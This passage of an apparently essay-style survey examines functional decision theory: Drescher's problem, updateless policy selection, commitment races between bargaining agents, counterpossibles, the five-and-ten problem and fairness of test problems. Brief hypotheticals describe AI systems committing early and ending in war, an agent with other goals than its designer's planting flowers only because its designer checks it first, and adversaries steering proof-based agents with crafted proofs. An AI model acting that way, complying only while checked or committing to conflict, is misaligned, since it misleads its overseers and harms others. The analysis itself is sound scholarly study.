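Some readers doubted that the first agent makes a mistake. Its axioms don't imply that the predictor's proofs are reliable, so it arguably has no reason to connect its act with her forecast. Another commenter compared the predictor to a rock, since the agent's decision doesn't affect what its calculation shows. But unlike a rock, the predictor would have responded to a different program, filling the box if the programmer had submitted one that simply takes one box.

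### Observing and calculating

FDT's rule for observations doesn't solve this problem, because the agent in Drescher's problem works out the prediction rather than observing it. An FDT agent takes one transparent box even though it can see the million, because seeing it doesn't change *P*, the probabilities in FDT's equation. But *P* also covers mathematical facts, so the result of a calculation does change it. Once the agent has calculated the prediction, *P* gives that prediction a probability of 1, and the rule for observations doesn't require the agent to go back to an earlier *P*.

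The agent will still take one box if its graph has an arrow from its decision function to the prediction. Setting the function's output to "one box" then resets the prediction, whatever the agent has calculated. But the agent needs a reason to draw that arrow, because it has checked the predictor's calculation step by step and doesn't think its decision could change the other calculations it has checked. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph, so their equation doesn't settle whether it would draw the arrow.

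Counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty if a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, he pays $10,000 to anyone he predicts would have paid. An agent that doesn't know the digit gives each case a 50% chance, so being someone who pays is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. If the agent then calculates that the digit is odd, the even case has a probability of zero and paying looks like a waste of $100. To pay, the agent has to be updateless about logical facts as well as observations, which means choosing by the beliefs it had before the calculation.

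### Choosing before calculating

Abram Demski proposed a way to do this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities the longer it runs. The agent runs it briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy, which here is a program that turns the results of a longer run into an action. It then does the longer run, applies the policy to the results, and takes the resulting action.

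In Drescher's problem, the first run has to be short enough for the predictor to reproduce. The agent doesn't yet know her prediction, but it expects her to respond to the policy it chooses. The policy "Take one box, whatever I calculate later" gets it $1,000,000. If the predictor fills the box for any agent that is at least 95% likely to take only that box, the agent can gain another $50 on average by taking both boxes 5% of the time.

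It is hard to decide when to stop the first run. If the run is too short, the probabilities are unreliable and the agent may commit itself to a foolish policy, but if it is too long, the agent already knows the prediction and takes both boxes. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on where to stop. With an earlier stop, the agent can handle more problems of this kind but also has to take crazier possibilities seriously. *Predictable Exploration* considers adding stages, so that the agent first decides how to decide. The designer would still have to pick the earliest stage that should influence the decision.

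One of Demski's examples shows that an agent may have to ignore even the fact that it exists. A designer builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it other goals, and runs it only after checking that it will plant the flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Demski's method leads it to plant them only if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If the designer has given it axioms about itself, or it can already see its surroundings, it chooses too late.

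The choice has to come early in the agent's reasoning, but it can come after the predictor has read the agent's code. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variation on mechanical blackmail. The blackmailer has already read the agent's original code, but the agent can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to make his threat. He would demand $100 million to prevent $150 million of damage. A CDT agent won't rewrite itself to refuse, because it thinks that doing so can't affect what he learns from the old code. If it is sure that he will make the threat, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. An agent that counts the logical effects of its decision does rewrite itself. The blackmailer can foresee this from the original code, so he doesn't make the threat.

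Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski, argued in 2024 that an agent can't avoid choosing a stopping point by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. He concluded that agents face a trade-off. Knowing a digit of pi may help an agent in many situations, but letting its actions depend on that digit can leave it worse off in others.

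Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent need not stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self must still decide, while it knows little, which later acts may depend on which later conclusions. Agents with different initial beliefs will decide this differently.

### Splitting $10

Demski's remedy works when one side chooses a policy and the other responds to it. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game in which it is less clear who should respond to whom. Soares and Fallenstein had taken the game from Slepnev. A human and an updateless agent that can fully simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human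 knows little about the agent except that it predicts well, so he writes 9, trusting it to foresee this. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1.

The essay also considers a $3 version, in which each player asks for either $1 or $2. Asking for $1 guarantees the human $1. Asking for $2 gets him $2 if the agent foresees it and asks for $1, and nothing if the agent also asks for $2. He should therefore ask for $2 if he thinks the agent is more than 50% likely to predict him correctly.

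Readers of the essay compared this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One said that God would lose at Chicken, because his opponent could commit to driving straight and God would know it. Another objected that this doesn't require a predictor, since a player who shows his number and leaves the room gets the same result. The outcome is the same, but Slepnev's human shows nobody his number, and he gets the advantage of moving first only because the agent can work out what he will write.

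The agent could instead adopt a policy of writing 5 no matter what it foresees. If the human knew about the policy, he would write 5 too. If he knew only that the agent predicts well, he would still write 9, and both would get nothing. Whether the policy benefits the agent therefore depends on how many opponents would change their number in response to it.

Suppose a share *s* of opponents demand $9 only from agents who would accept $1, and offer $5 to the rest. All the others demand $9 regardless. The agent's expected payoffs are:

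Accept: $1

Refuse: *s* × $5 + (1 − *s*) × $0 = *s* × $5

Refusing is better if *s* is above 20%. On average, refusing earns $1.50 if *s* is 30% and 50 cents if *s* is 10%.

An FDT agent needs the value of *s* to make this comparison, and FDT doesn't supply it. If the opponents' behaviour is fixed, the agent can estimate *s* as it would any other fact. But the opponents may be FDT agents too, each choosing whether to demand $9 regardless. If the policies of the agents they face are fixed, an opponent gains nothing by being stubborn. Any opponent gets $9 from an agent who accepts, but a refusal leaves a flexible opponent with $5 and a stubborn one with nothing. However, if enough opponents are stubborn to push *s* below 20%, the agents do best to accept, and every opponent gets $9. The agents would prefer to be known as refusers before that many opponents become stubborn. Each side wants the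 other to treat its policy as fixed, and FDT doesn't determine which side should do so.

FDT does help if the two players are close copies and neither knows which role it has, because they will treat their choices as linked and ask for $5 each. With less similar players, an agent can reduce its losses by sometimes accepting. If it accepts the $1 offer 55% of the time, an opponent who demands $9 gets only $4.95 on average, so a flexible opponent will offer an even split instead. The agent now expects *s* × $5 + (1 − *s*) × $0.55, which is better than always accepting if *s* is above about 10%. This halves the threshold, but the agent still has to estimate *s* and assume that $5 is the fair share.

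### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who care only about consequences have a reason to commit as soon as possible. Such agents give in to commitments they learn about and exploit anyone who will give in to theirs. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash.

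Here too, the race depends on the order of reasoning, not on clock time. An agent that thinks carefully about its opponent may discover that the opponent will demand $9, which leaves it to choose between $1 and nothing. It could have avoided this by committing before it thought about the opponent at all. It therefore has a reason to commit when it knows least about whether the commitment is wise. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh this reason against the benefits of further thought, but he expects them to commit much sooner than they otherwise should.

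Updateless agents are especially prone to this. Demski had already pointed out that such an agent wants to settle its policy before anyone else does and to know how everyone else will respond. It can often have both against opponents who choose their best response to whatever policy they face, but two updateless agents can't both have this advantage over each other.

*The Commitment Races problem* imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they find they are committed to war. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most she could have got. When two players split $10, both solutions give each player $5. But if the first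 player can receive at most $5, the Nash solution still gives each player $5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her $3.33 and her partner $6.67, two-thirds of each player's maximum. If each player insists on the solution that favours her, their demands total $11.67 and neither gets anything.

Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but by September 2020 he thought they were among the most important things to think about. He also recalled once resolving to be updateless from then on, and said he was glad he had been unable to bind himself.

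### Attempts to avoid the race

FDT doesn't stop an agent from entering these races. Soto points out that FDT needs beliefs about how one computation affects another, and if those beliefs favour committing without further thought, an FDT agent will do so. He also doubts that greater intelligence would remove the problem, because an agent's opponents may become harder to predict as fast as the agent gets better at predicting. He put the chance at under 50% that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on a similar, high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

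One of Soto's readers suggested that agents should ignore their observations but use everything they calculate. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. But they would refuse to pay when the digit of pi is odd, and would take both boxes in Drescher's problem if they treated the calculated prediction as fixed. The reader thought such losses rare enough to accept. Soto answered that bargaining may often have the same structure, and that other agents may not give up the advantage of committing early.

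Another proposal is to make commitments binding only after a delay, at the end of which each side could withdraw its own in light of the other's. Both sides would have to adopt the rule, and its designers expected new races over the final decision. A third idea is for an agent to give its opponent the best payoff only if the opponent visibly plays its part in an outcome the agent considers fair. This gives opponents a reason to be fair, but the agent has to think about them before it commits, which the race discourages. The two sides may also disagree about what is fair.

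*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, proposed that an agent resist its opponent's influence by committing itself before simulating the opponent. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument and claimed only that his method might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from leading to disaster. Committing first protects an agent from giving in to a demand it has foreseen, but two agents who each commit to demanding $9 in this way still get nothing.

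In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, two agents might agree that if their demands clash, they will leave the $10 unclaimed without also fighting over it. Such an agreement makes a clash less harmful, but it doesn't settle how much either agent should demand.

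## How can an agent tell what depends on its decision function?

FDT's equation requires a graph of everything that would change if the agent's decision function returned a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has an accurate graph, and they call finding a general method for constructing one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In the examples so far, whoever described the problem judged where to draw the graph's arrows. They drew arrows from the function to a twin's move or a prediction, but not to termites or a lesion. Critics think the lack of a method is an even more serious problem, because FDT gives no recommendation until somebody supplies a graph.

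### Supposing the impossible

A counterpossible question, such as what would follow if a function that returns "one box" returned "two boxes" instead, can have several meanings. The online essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Taken literally, the supposition implies, after two subtractions, that 0 does not equal 0. It could instead mean that addition works normally except on this pair of numbers, or that the numeral "1048" stands for some other number, which would leave arithmetic unchanged. Likewise, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes could mean that FDT makes a single exception, that it follows a different procedure throughout, or that "FDT" names another theory. A predictor might respond differently in each case.

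Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, and that they accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He adds that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because she would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while rejecting something they entail. James Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to present FDT as an ordinary expected utility theory, assumes coherent probabilities. Schwarz also asks whether FDT's other outputs stay fixed when the agent imagines changing one. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

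Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty of telling what depends on a decision function technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change, and people do this fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians is fair until the agent works out what her function will return. After that, she is more like someone asking what would follow if a theorem she has just proved were false.

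Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Such agents exist, so she can imagine being one without contradicting arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant, in which she imagines using a different decision function, but rejected it because the predictor studied her actual function. For the forecast to match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the imagined one, which is the original problem.

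### Why Pearl's methods don't carry over

CDT needs a graph too, but Judea Pearl has explained how to find causal structure by observation and experiment. In his models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes an intervention as deleting one variable's equation and replacing that variable with a constant in all the others. In the smoking lesion problem, an experimenter could in principle make people smoke or abstain regardless of their lesions, which would override the usual equation for smoking without changing the lesions.

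Nobody can intervene on a mathematical function by deleting the equation that sets its output, because the output follows from the function's definition and from axioms that also determine the outputs of other functions. Methods for discovering causal graphs from observations look at which variables are statistically independent. They commonly assume faithfulness, which *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) defines as the condition that the only independencies are those the graph implies. But a function's output for a fixed input never varies, and a constant is independent of everything, so these methods would find no arrows to or from it.

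An agent who hasn't yet worked out her decision function's output still considers more than one output possible. Levinstein and Soares suggest, in a note to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that she can partly infer what depends on that output from her conditional probabilities. If she thinks the prediction will match her output, that is some evidence that the prediction depends on it. But her probabilities show the same pattern if she thinks a gene is correlated with her choice, and under FDT she should ignore the gene.

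In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski replies that CDT also takes its graph as given. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The two always make the same move, so the robot might more easily conclude that it controls the simulation than that they run on separate, causally independent computers. This suggests that a learning agent could arrive at some of FDT's arrows, though Demski warns that it would do so by accident and not on any principle. He also argued that causal theorists must face counterpossibles because physics is ultimately mathematics, but withdrew this after another commenter pointed out that one can define a causal counterfactual by changing the state of a physical system partway through.

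### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own source code might try to prove what depends on its act. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can go wrong in a trivial choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent is a program designed to maximize its money, and its environment is a second program that pays whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

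If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the $5, since 5 is greater than 0.
2. The environment pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
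4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this by going through the first three steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's conclusion, "If it takes $10, it gets $0", is true in the logician's sense because the agent never takes the $10. The agent's mistake is using this kind of "if" to make a choice. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. They add that learning or thinking more about the problem won't help the agent, since its reasoning is valid and it never takes the $10 to see what happens.

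An FDT agent with the right graph takes the $10, because the graph shows that the environment pays whatever the function outputs. The five-and-ten problem shows what can happen when an agent has to work out the dependencies for itself, so it isn't a counterexample to FDT's equation.

The program described above treats its two options differently: it takes the $10 by default and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that looks for any proof of what both acts pay, then takes the act with the higher proven payoff. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. Checking short proofs first should work here, because the environment's code quickly yields a proof that taking the $10 pays $10. In a more complicated environment, the spurious proof could be shorter.

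### Attempted repairs

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains one repair, which is to make the agent willing to defy any proof about what it will do. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. Any such proof would then be wrong, so none exists in a sound system of axioms. This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0. The environment's code implies that taking it pays $10, so the spurious proof could be extended in a few steps to prove that the agent won't take it. Without some rule of this kind, an adversary could get the agent to perform any act by showing it a suitable proof.

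Proof-based agents can discover some dependencies that nobody has specified for them. For example, a proof-based agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against FairBot can prove, before it decides, that if it cooperates, FairBot will find a proof that it does and cooperate too. The agent therefore learns that cooperating pays $1,000,000. Barasz and colleagues accordingly describe the logic of provability as a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning. Demski cites modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory that uses this logic, as a toy model of FDT. A modal UDT agent works out what is possible from what it can and can't prove.

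But a proof-based agent can also prove too much, which is why it takes both boxes in Drescher's problem. And it needs the exact code of everything it deals with, which no agent has outside such toy problems.

The logical inductors that Demski used for choosing a policy early don't require an agent to be certain of everything that follows from its beliefs. This answers part of Schwarz's complaint about incoherence, because the agent can be unsure what its function will return and can condition on each possible output. However, Demski grants that this gives only an evidential conditional, which matches FDT in some problems but not in general. An agent that is nearly certain it will take the $5 could also believe almost anything about what would happen if it took the $10, like the EDT agent in the cosmic ray problem.

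The agent could correct such beliefs in the case of the two bills by occasionally acting at random, but this doesn't work in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent usually decides to take both boxes but, at random, takes only Box B 1% of the time, and the predictor foresees its decisions but not its random actions. Box B will nearly always be empty when the agent takes it alone, so the agent will conclude that taking one box pays nothing.

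More recent proposals don't solve this problem either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this. An agent that used them could reason about itself without inconsistency but would still need a way to work out what depends on its choice.

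*Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests discarding any hypothetical in which every statement can be proved. If FDT recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two boxes leads to a contradiction, so only the true recommendation survives. The essay presents this idea as speculative, and it seems circular, because if FDT had recommended two boxes, that recommendation would have survived instead. The test could identify what a finished theory recommends, but it can't help the theory reach a recommendation.

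### Does it matter how the predictor predicts?

MacAskill objects that most predictors would not need to model the agent's reasoning. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. Or the predictor might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will struggle not to take it. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares accept this when the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill thinks this result removes much of the reason for wanting FDT, because the case for taking one box did not seem to depend on how the predictor makes the prediction.

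Several commenters accepted taking both boxes when the predictor goes by a trait such as nationality. An Englishman whose box is empty because he is English gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. One commenter noted that EDT may well agree, since someone who knows he is English learns nothing more about the box from his own choice. FDT and EDT therefore disagree about such predictors only when the agent doesn't know whether he has the trait, as with a hidden gene.

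Demski also points out that a trait can be connected with how people reason. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. If a Scottish agent who read it imagines choosing differently, she should perhaps imagine the rest of that 10% choosing differently too. That might or might not be enough to change a forecast based on the national average.

MacAskill next imagines a series of cases, each slightly more complicated than the last, from something like a lesion to a full predictor. At some point in the series, FDT switches from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. A commenter replied that a traveller choosing the cheaper of two hotels also switches abruptly when one price rises slightly.

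This is a good answer if the agent is unsure whether the prediction depends on her function, because the two options are equally good at the point where she switches. But if she knows every physical detail and dependence is all or nothing, the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 in a single step. The traveller faces no such jump. To avoid it, FDT would need a notion of dependence that comes in degrees.

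Bentham's Bulldog compares two ways of predicting whether an agent will take one box or both. The first box contains $3,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The second always contains $1,000. One predictor checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, and the other runs a simulation that errs in exactly the same cases. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor uses the gene, because the second box adds $1,000. If the predictor uses the simulation, FDT recommends taking only the first box, which is worth $2,997 on average, compared with $1,003 for taking both. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the method shouldn't matter if the predictions never differ.

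A defender can reply that the two methods wouldn't always agree about FDT agents, who would take two boxes when the predictor uses their genes and one box when it uses a simulation, even though their genes are the same in both cases. But Bentham's Bulldog also describes a case in which both predictors send a signal, and the signal that arrives first determines what is in the box. The agent then makes only one choice, so the methods can agree. FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation's signal has more than about a 33% chance of arriving first. To reach this answer, the agent has to imagine the simulation's output changing while the gene stays the same, although the two never disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to CDT, that its hypotheticals contain perfect predictors that make mistakes.

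### When do two systems compute the same function?

Even if a predictor models the agent, the model may be only roughly accurate. Levinstein and Soares think that a decent approximation's output should still vary with the agent's, but they have no theory of how similar the two must be. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such a theory is possible. For example, it is unclear whether a change in the output of one AI model's algorithm would mean a change in its successor's.

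If an agent tests for dependence by asking what she would expect the other algorithm to do if she learned the output of her own, she brings back the correlations that FDT was supposed to exclude. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, makes them ill and more likely to smoke. The program's output correlates with the agent's choice, but not smoking wouldn't change whether it found a lesion.

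MacAskill raises the problem even for exact copies. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it puts a minus sign in front of positive results and leaves it off negative ones. The calculator is computing a different function if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if the convention abroad is the reverse of ours. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which function it is computing, and therefore no fact about whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm.

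A commenter answered that it is enough for the two calculators to be isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. If the agent's simulation prints "deux boîtes" when she says "two boxes", she can still see that the outputs correspond. FDT may need even less than an isomorphism, because on either interpretation the foreign calculator's display depends on the sum of 6288 and 1048, so the graph has an arrow from that sum to each display.

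MacAskill's harder example is that some part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm under a sufficiently strange interpretation. Most accounts of computation allow this, because physical states can be matched with computational ones in many ways, so one physical process can run many algorithms at once. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such matches and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding one. He thinks there must be a fact about which computations a system performs, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on it. This argument gives other people a reason to look for an account too, but it doesn't provide one. He also suggests treating these dependencies as subjective, like a person's probabilities, though he concedes that this gives the theory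 even more room for arbitrary choices.

### Two cases in which the graph decides

In Psychopath Button, a case devised by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she very much wants to live. Levinstein and Soares draw an arrow from her decision function to whether she is a psychopath, because they take being a psychopath to be a matter of how a person would act in various circumstances. If her function's output were "press", she would be a psychopath and would die, so she doesn't press.

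In a note, they mention another graph, in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and sometimes controls her actions directly. Her function's output then has no effect on whether she is a psychopath. Suppose she thinks that, whenever her function is in control, there is a 5% chance she is a psychopath. Suppose also that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to her and dying is worth −100. Pressing is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and FDT recommends it. Egan's story doesn't settle which graph is correct.

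Murder Lesion, which Joyce discussed in 2012, raises the same difficulty. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot and cares only about her country. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. A brain lesion that 20% of people have strengthens their resolve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of the others can, and they always hit.

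An EDT agent doesn't shoot. Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so she values shooting at about −16.7. A CDT agent starts by assigning a 20% chance to having the lesion, but she raises that estimate as she leans towards shooting. On Joyce's account, her deliberation ends when the estimate reaches 25% and she values both options at 0.

To apply FDT, one might put the decision function where the CDT agent's graph has her act, with an arrow running to it from the lesion. Levinstein and Soares rule this out because a lesion can't change what a function returns. They suppose instead that everyone has one of two built-in routines, one of which sometimes shoots automatically while the other sometimes abstains automatically. The lesion affects which routine a person has. In the remaining cases FDT controls the act, and this happens equally often with and without the lesion. When FDT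 is in control, the values are:

Shoot: 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

Abstain: 0

FDT therefore recommends shooting. If the routines override it with probability *y*, shooting is worth 2 − 2*y* overall, which is still positive unless they always override it.

Joyce's story fits a different graph at least as well. Suppose that anyone who decides to shoot still needs the nerve to pull the trigger, which 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of the others have. Everyone else loses their nerve and abstains. The values are then:

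Shoot: 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4

Abstain: 0

FDT now recommends abstaining, because a decision to shoot takes effect mostly in people who will miss. This graph has no arrow into the decision function either. It also gives Joyce's shooting rates if everyone else in the population decides to shoot. Levinstein and Soares's graph can't give those rates if FDT's output is "shoot", because the routines would have to override it 110% of the time.

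Levinstein and Soares accept that different details make different problems with different correct answers. But then FDT doesn't give an answer to Murder Lesion as Joyce told it. Somebody has to choose a graph first, and a theorist who already has a view about shooting can choose the one that supports it. Two rules limit this freedom: no physical fact can change what a function returns, and exact copies of a function must give the same output. These rules are enough for exact twins and perfect simulations. They also exclude the graph on which FDT would have agreed with CDT about Murder Lesion, a result that Levinstein and Soares say would have cast doubt on their diagnosis of CDT. But they don't determine whether the lesion acts through a person's routines or her nerve, or whether being a psychopath depends on one's decision function.

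Causal theorists can also choose a graph to suit the answer they want, but an experiment could in principle prove them wrong. Surgeons could remove the lesion from some people and see whether they still shoot. The same experiment would test the causal arrows in an FDT agent's graph, including the one from the lesion to a person's nerve. It is much less clear what experiment could test an arrow from her decision function to her being a psychopath. FDT's answer to Psychopath Button fits Levinstein and Soares's view of what psychopaths are, but it therefore gives the theory little independent support.

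## Does functional decision theory do better than both rivals?

Proponents of FDT defend it mainly by its results. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it appears superior to CDT and EDT in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it. Since the three theories often agree, "superior" has to mean that FDT never does worse than either rival and sometimes does better. They don't claim to have proved this, but they were unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than another theory. They add that they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal, or even what optimality would formally mean.

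The table shows what each theory recommends in three of the cases already described and how its followers do on average, assuming that the predictors never err and that the chance of termites is 1%. The averages include people who never receive a letter.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma | Defect: $1,000 | Cooperate: $1,000,000 | Cooperate: $1,000,000 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse: −$10,000 | Pay: −$10,990 | Refuse: −$10,000 |
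| Mechanical blackmail | Pay: −$1,000 | Pay: −$1,000 | Refuse: $0 |

CDT does as well as FDT only in XOR blackmail, and EDT does so only in the twin dilemma. Updateless EDT does as well as FDT in all three problems, so the table shows an advantage for FDT only over the two standard theories.

Three cases can't establish how FDT does on every fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the worry that FDT is mistaken about what an agent controls, that they happened to pick problems where the mistake helps, and that FDT will lose on some fair problem nobody has devised yet. They reply that CDT's hypotheticals are no more realistic than FDT's. This removes one reason to expect FDT to lose on such a problem, but it doesn't rule that out.

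### The argument from wealth

Lewis's paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gave the argument from wealth its name. The agents in these problems want only money, and those who follow FDT predictably end up with more of it, so FDT seems to be the better guide.

Causal theorists reply that the agents had different opportunities. A fair comparison would give one-boxers and two-boxers boxes with the same contents, and the two-boxers would then leave with $1,000 more.

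Yudkowsky and Soares answer that anyone can get the better opportunity by predictably taking one box. A causal theorist can reply that this opportunity was no longer available when the agent chose, because the predictor had already left.

Proponents of FDT also reject some comparisons of wealth. In the smoking lesion problem, people who abstain live longer on average, yet FDT recommends smoking. In Murder Lesion, *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that agents who shoot may end up worse off on average than agents who don't, but attributes this to factors outside FDT's control, as two-boxers do with the empty box in Newcomb's problem.

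A better comparison would assign each person a decision theory at random, as in a medical trial, before any predictor studied them, and would give twins the same theory. Lesions would then be equally common in every group, so the FDT group would enjoy smoking and be no less healthy than the EDT group. The FDT group would also do better than the CDT group in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor would foresee what each assigned theory recommends. The trial would produce the averages in the table.

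However, the trial measures the effects of giving someone a decision theory. A causal theorist can accept its results as a reason to give people FDT and still deny that FDT identifies the rational act.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use several standards without distinguishing them. Sometimes they ask how well FDT agents do over their lifetimes, sometimes how an agent would do on average if she faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes how she does in possible worlds other than her own. MacAskill argues that none of these standards clearly favours FDT. Lifetime results depend on which problems the world contains, and CDT and EDT could also do well in suitably chosen possible worlds. The experimenter in the trial would face the same difficulty in deciding which problems to include.

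### Which problems are fair?

No theory does best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT agents don't get the money in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares consider both arrangements unfair, because the first rewards a method of deciding and the second rewards behaviour in a different problem.

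In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz asks why the second arrangement is any less fair than Newcomb's own. In his version, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has predicted what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicted that she would take both boxes there, and nothing if it predicted that she would take one. A transparent box beside it contains $1,000. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but if the demon is right, people who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and people who would take two get $1,001,000.

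Yudkowsky and Soares's wording distinguishes the two problems. Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice the agent now faces, while the demon responds to a choice she would make in a different problem. But the wording doesn't explain why doing well in the first kind of problem should count for more than doing well in the second.

One of Schwarz's readers argued that the first kind is far more common, because people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character and rarely punish them for being trustworthy. Schwarz granted that such problems might be common if people cared only about things like money or pleasure. But real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation, which can give them ordinary reasons to cooperate.

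If the predictor and the demon are each right 99% of the time, a one-boxer averages $979,000 more than a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem and $980,000 less in Newcomb's Revenge. The better disposition is therefore the one that suits the more likely problem. An FDT agent can take this into account, since her output in Newcomb's problem also affects what the demon detects. If she initially thought she was at least as likely to meet the demon as the predictor, she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She can still do worse than a two-boxer when she meets the demon, but she won't do worse on average over the two problems if her initial probabilities were accurate.

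Yudkowsky and Soares use an example to show why they have no formal definition of fairness. Somebody has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose the players can press a red or a blue button and the copy presses red. A CDT agent can escape punishment by pressing blue, but Fiona can't, because she and her copy always press the same button.

The game seems to satisfy the definition, since each player's payoff depends only on which button she presses, but it is intuitively unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a similar game that uses a copy of *him*, which he would also lose. However, they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

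Without a definition of "fair", nobody can systematically test the claim that FDT does best on fair problems, and a defender of FDT could dismiss any problem where it does worse than a rival as unfair. MacAskill says it is a weak argument for FDT that it does best in a class of problems its proponents can't define or show to be important.

### Before or after the observation?

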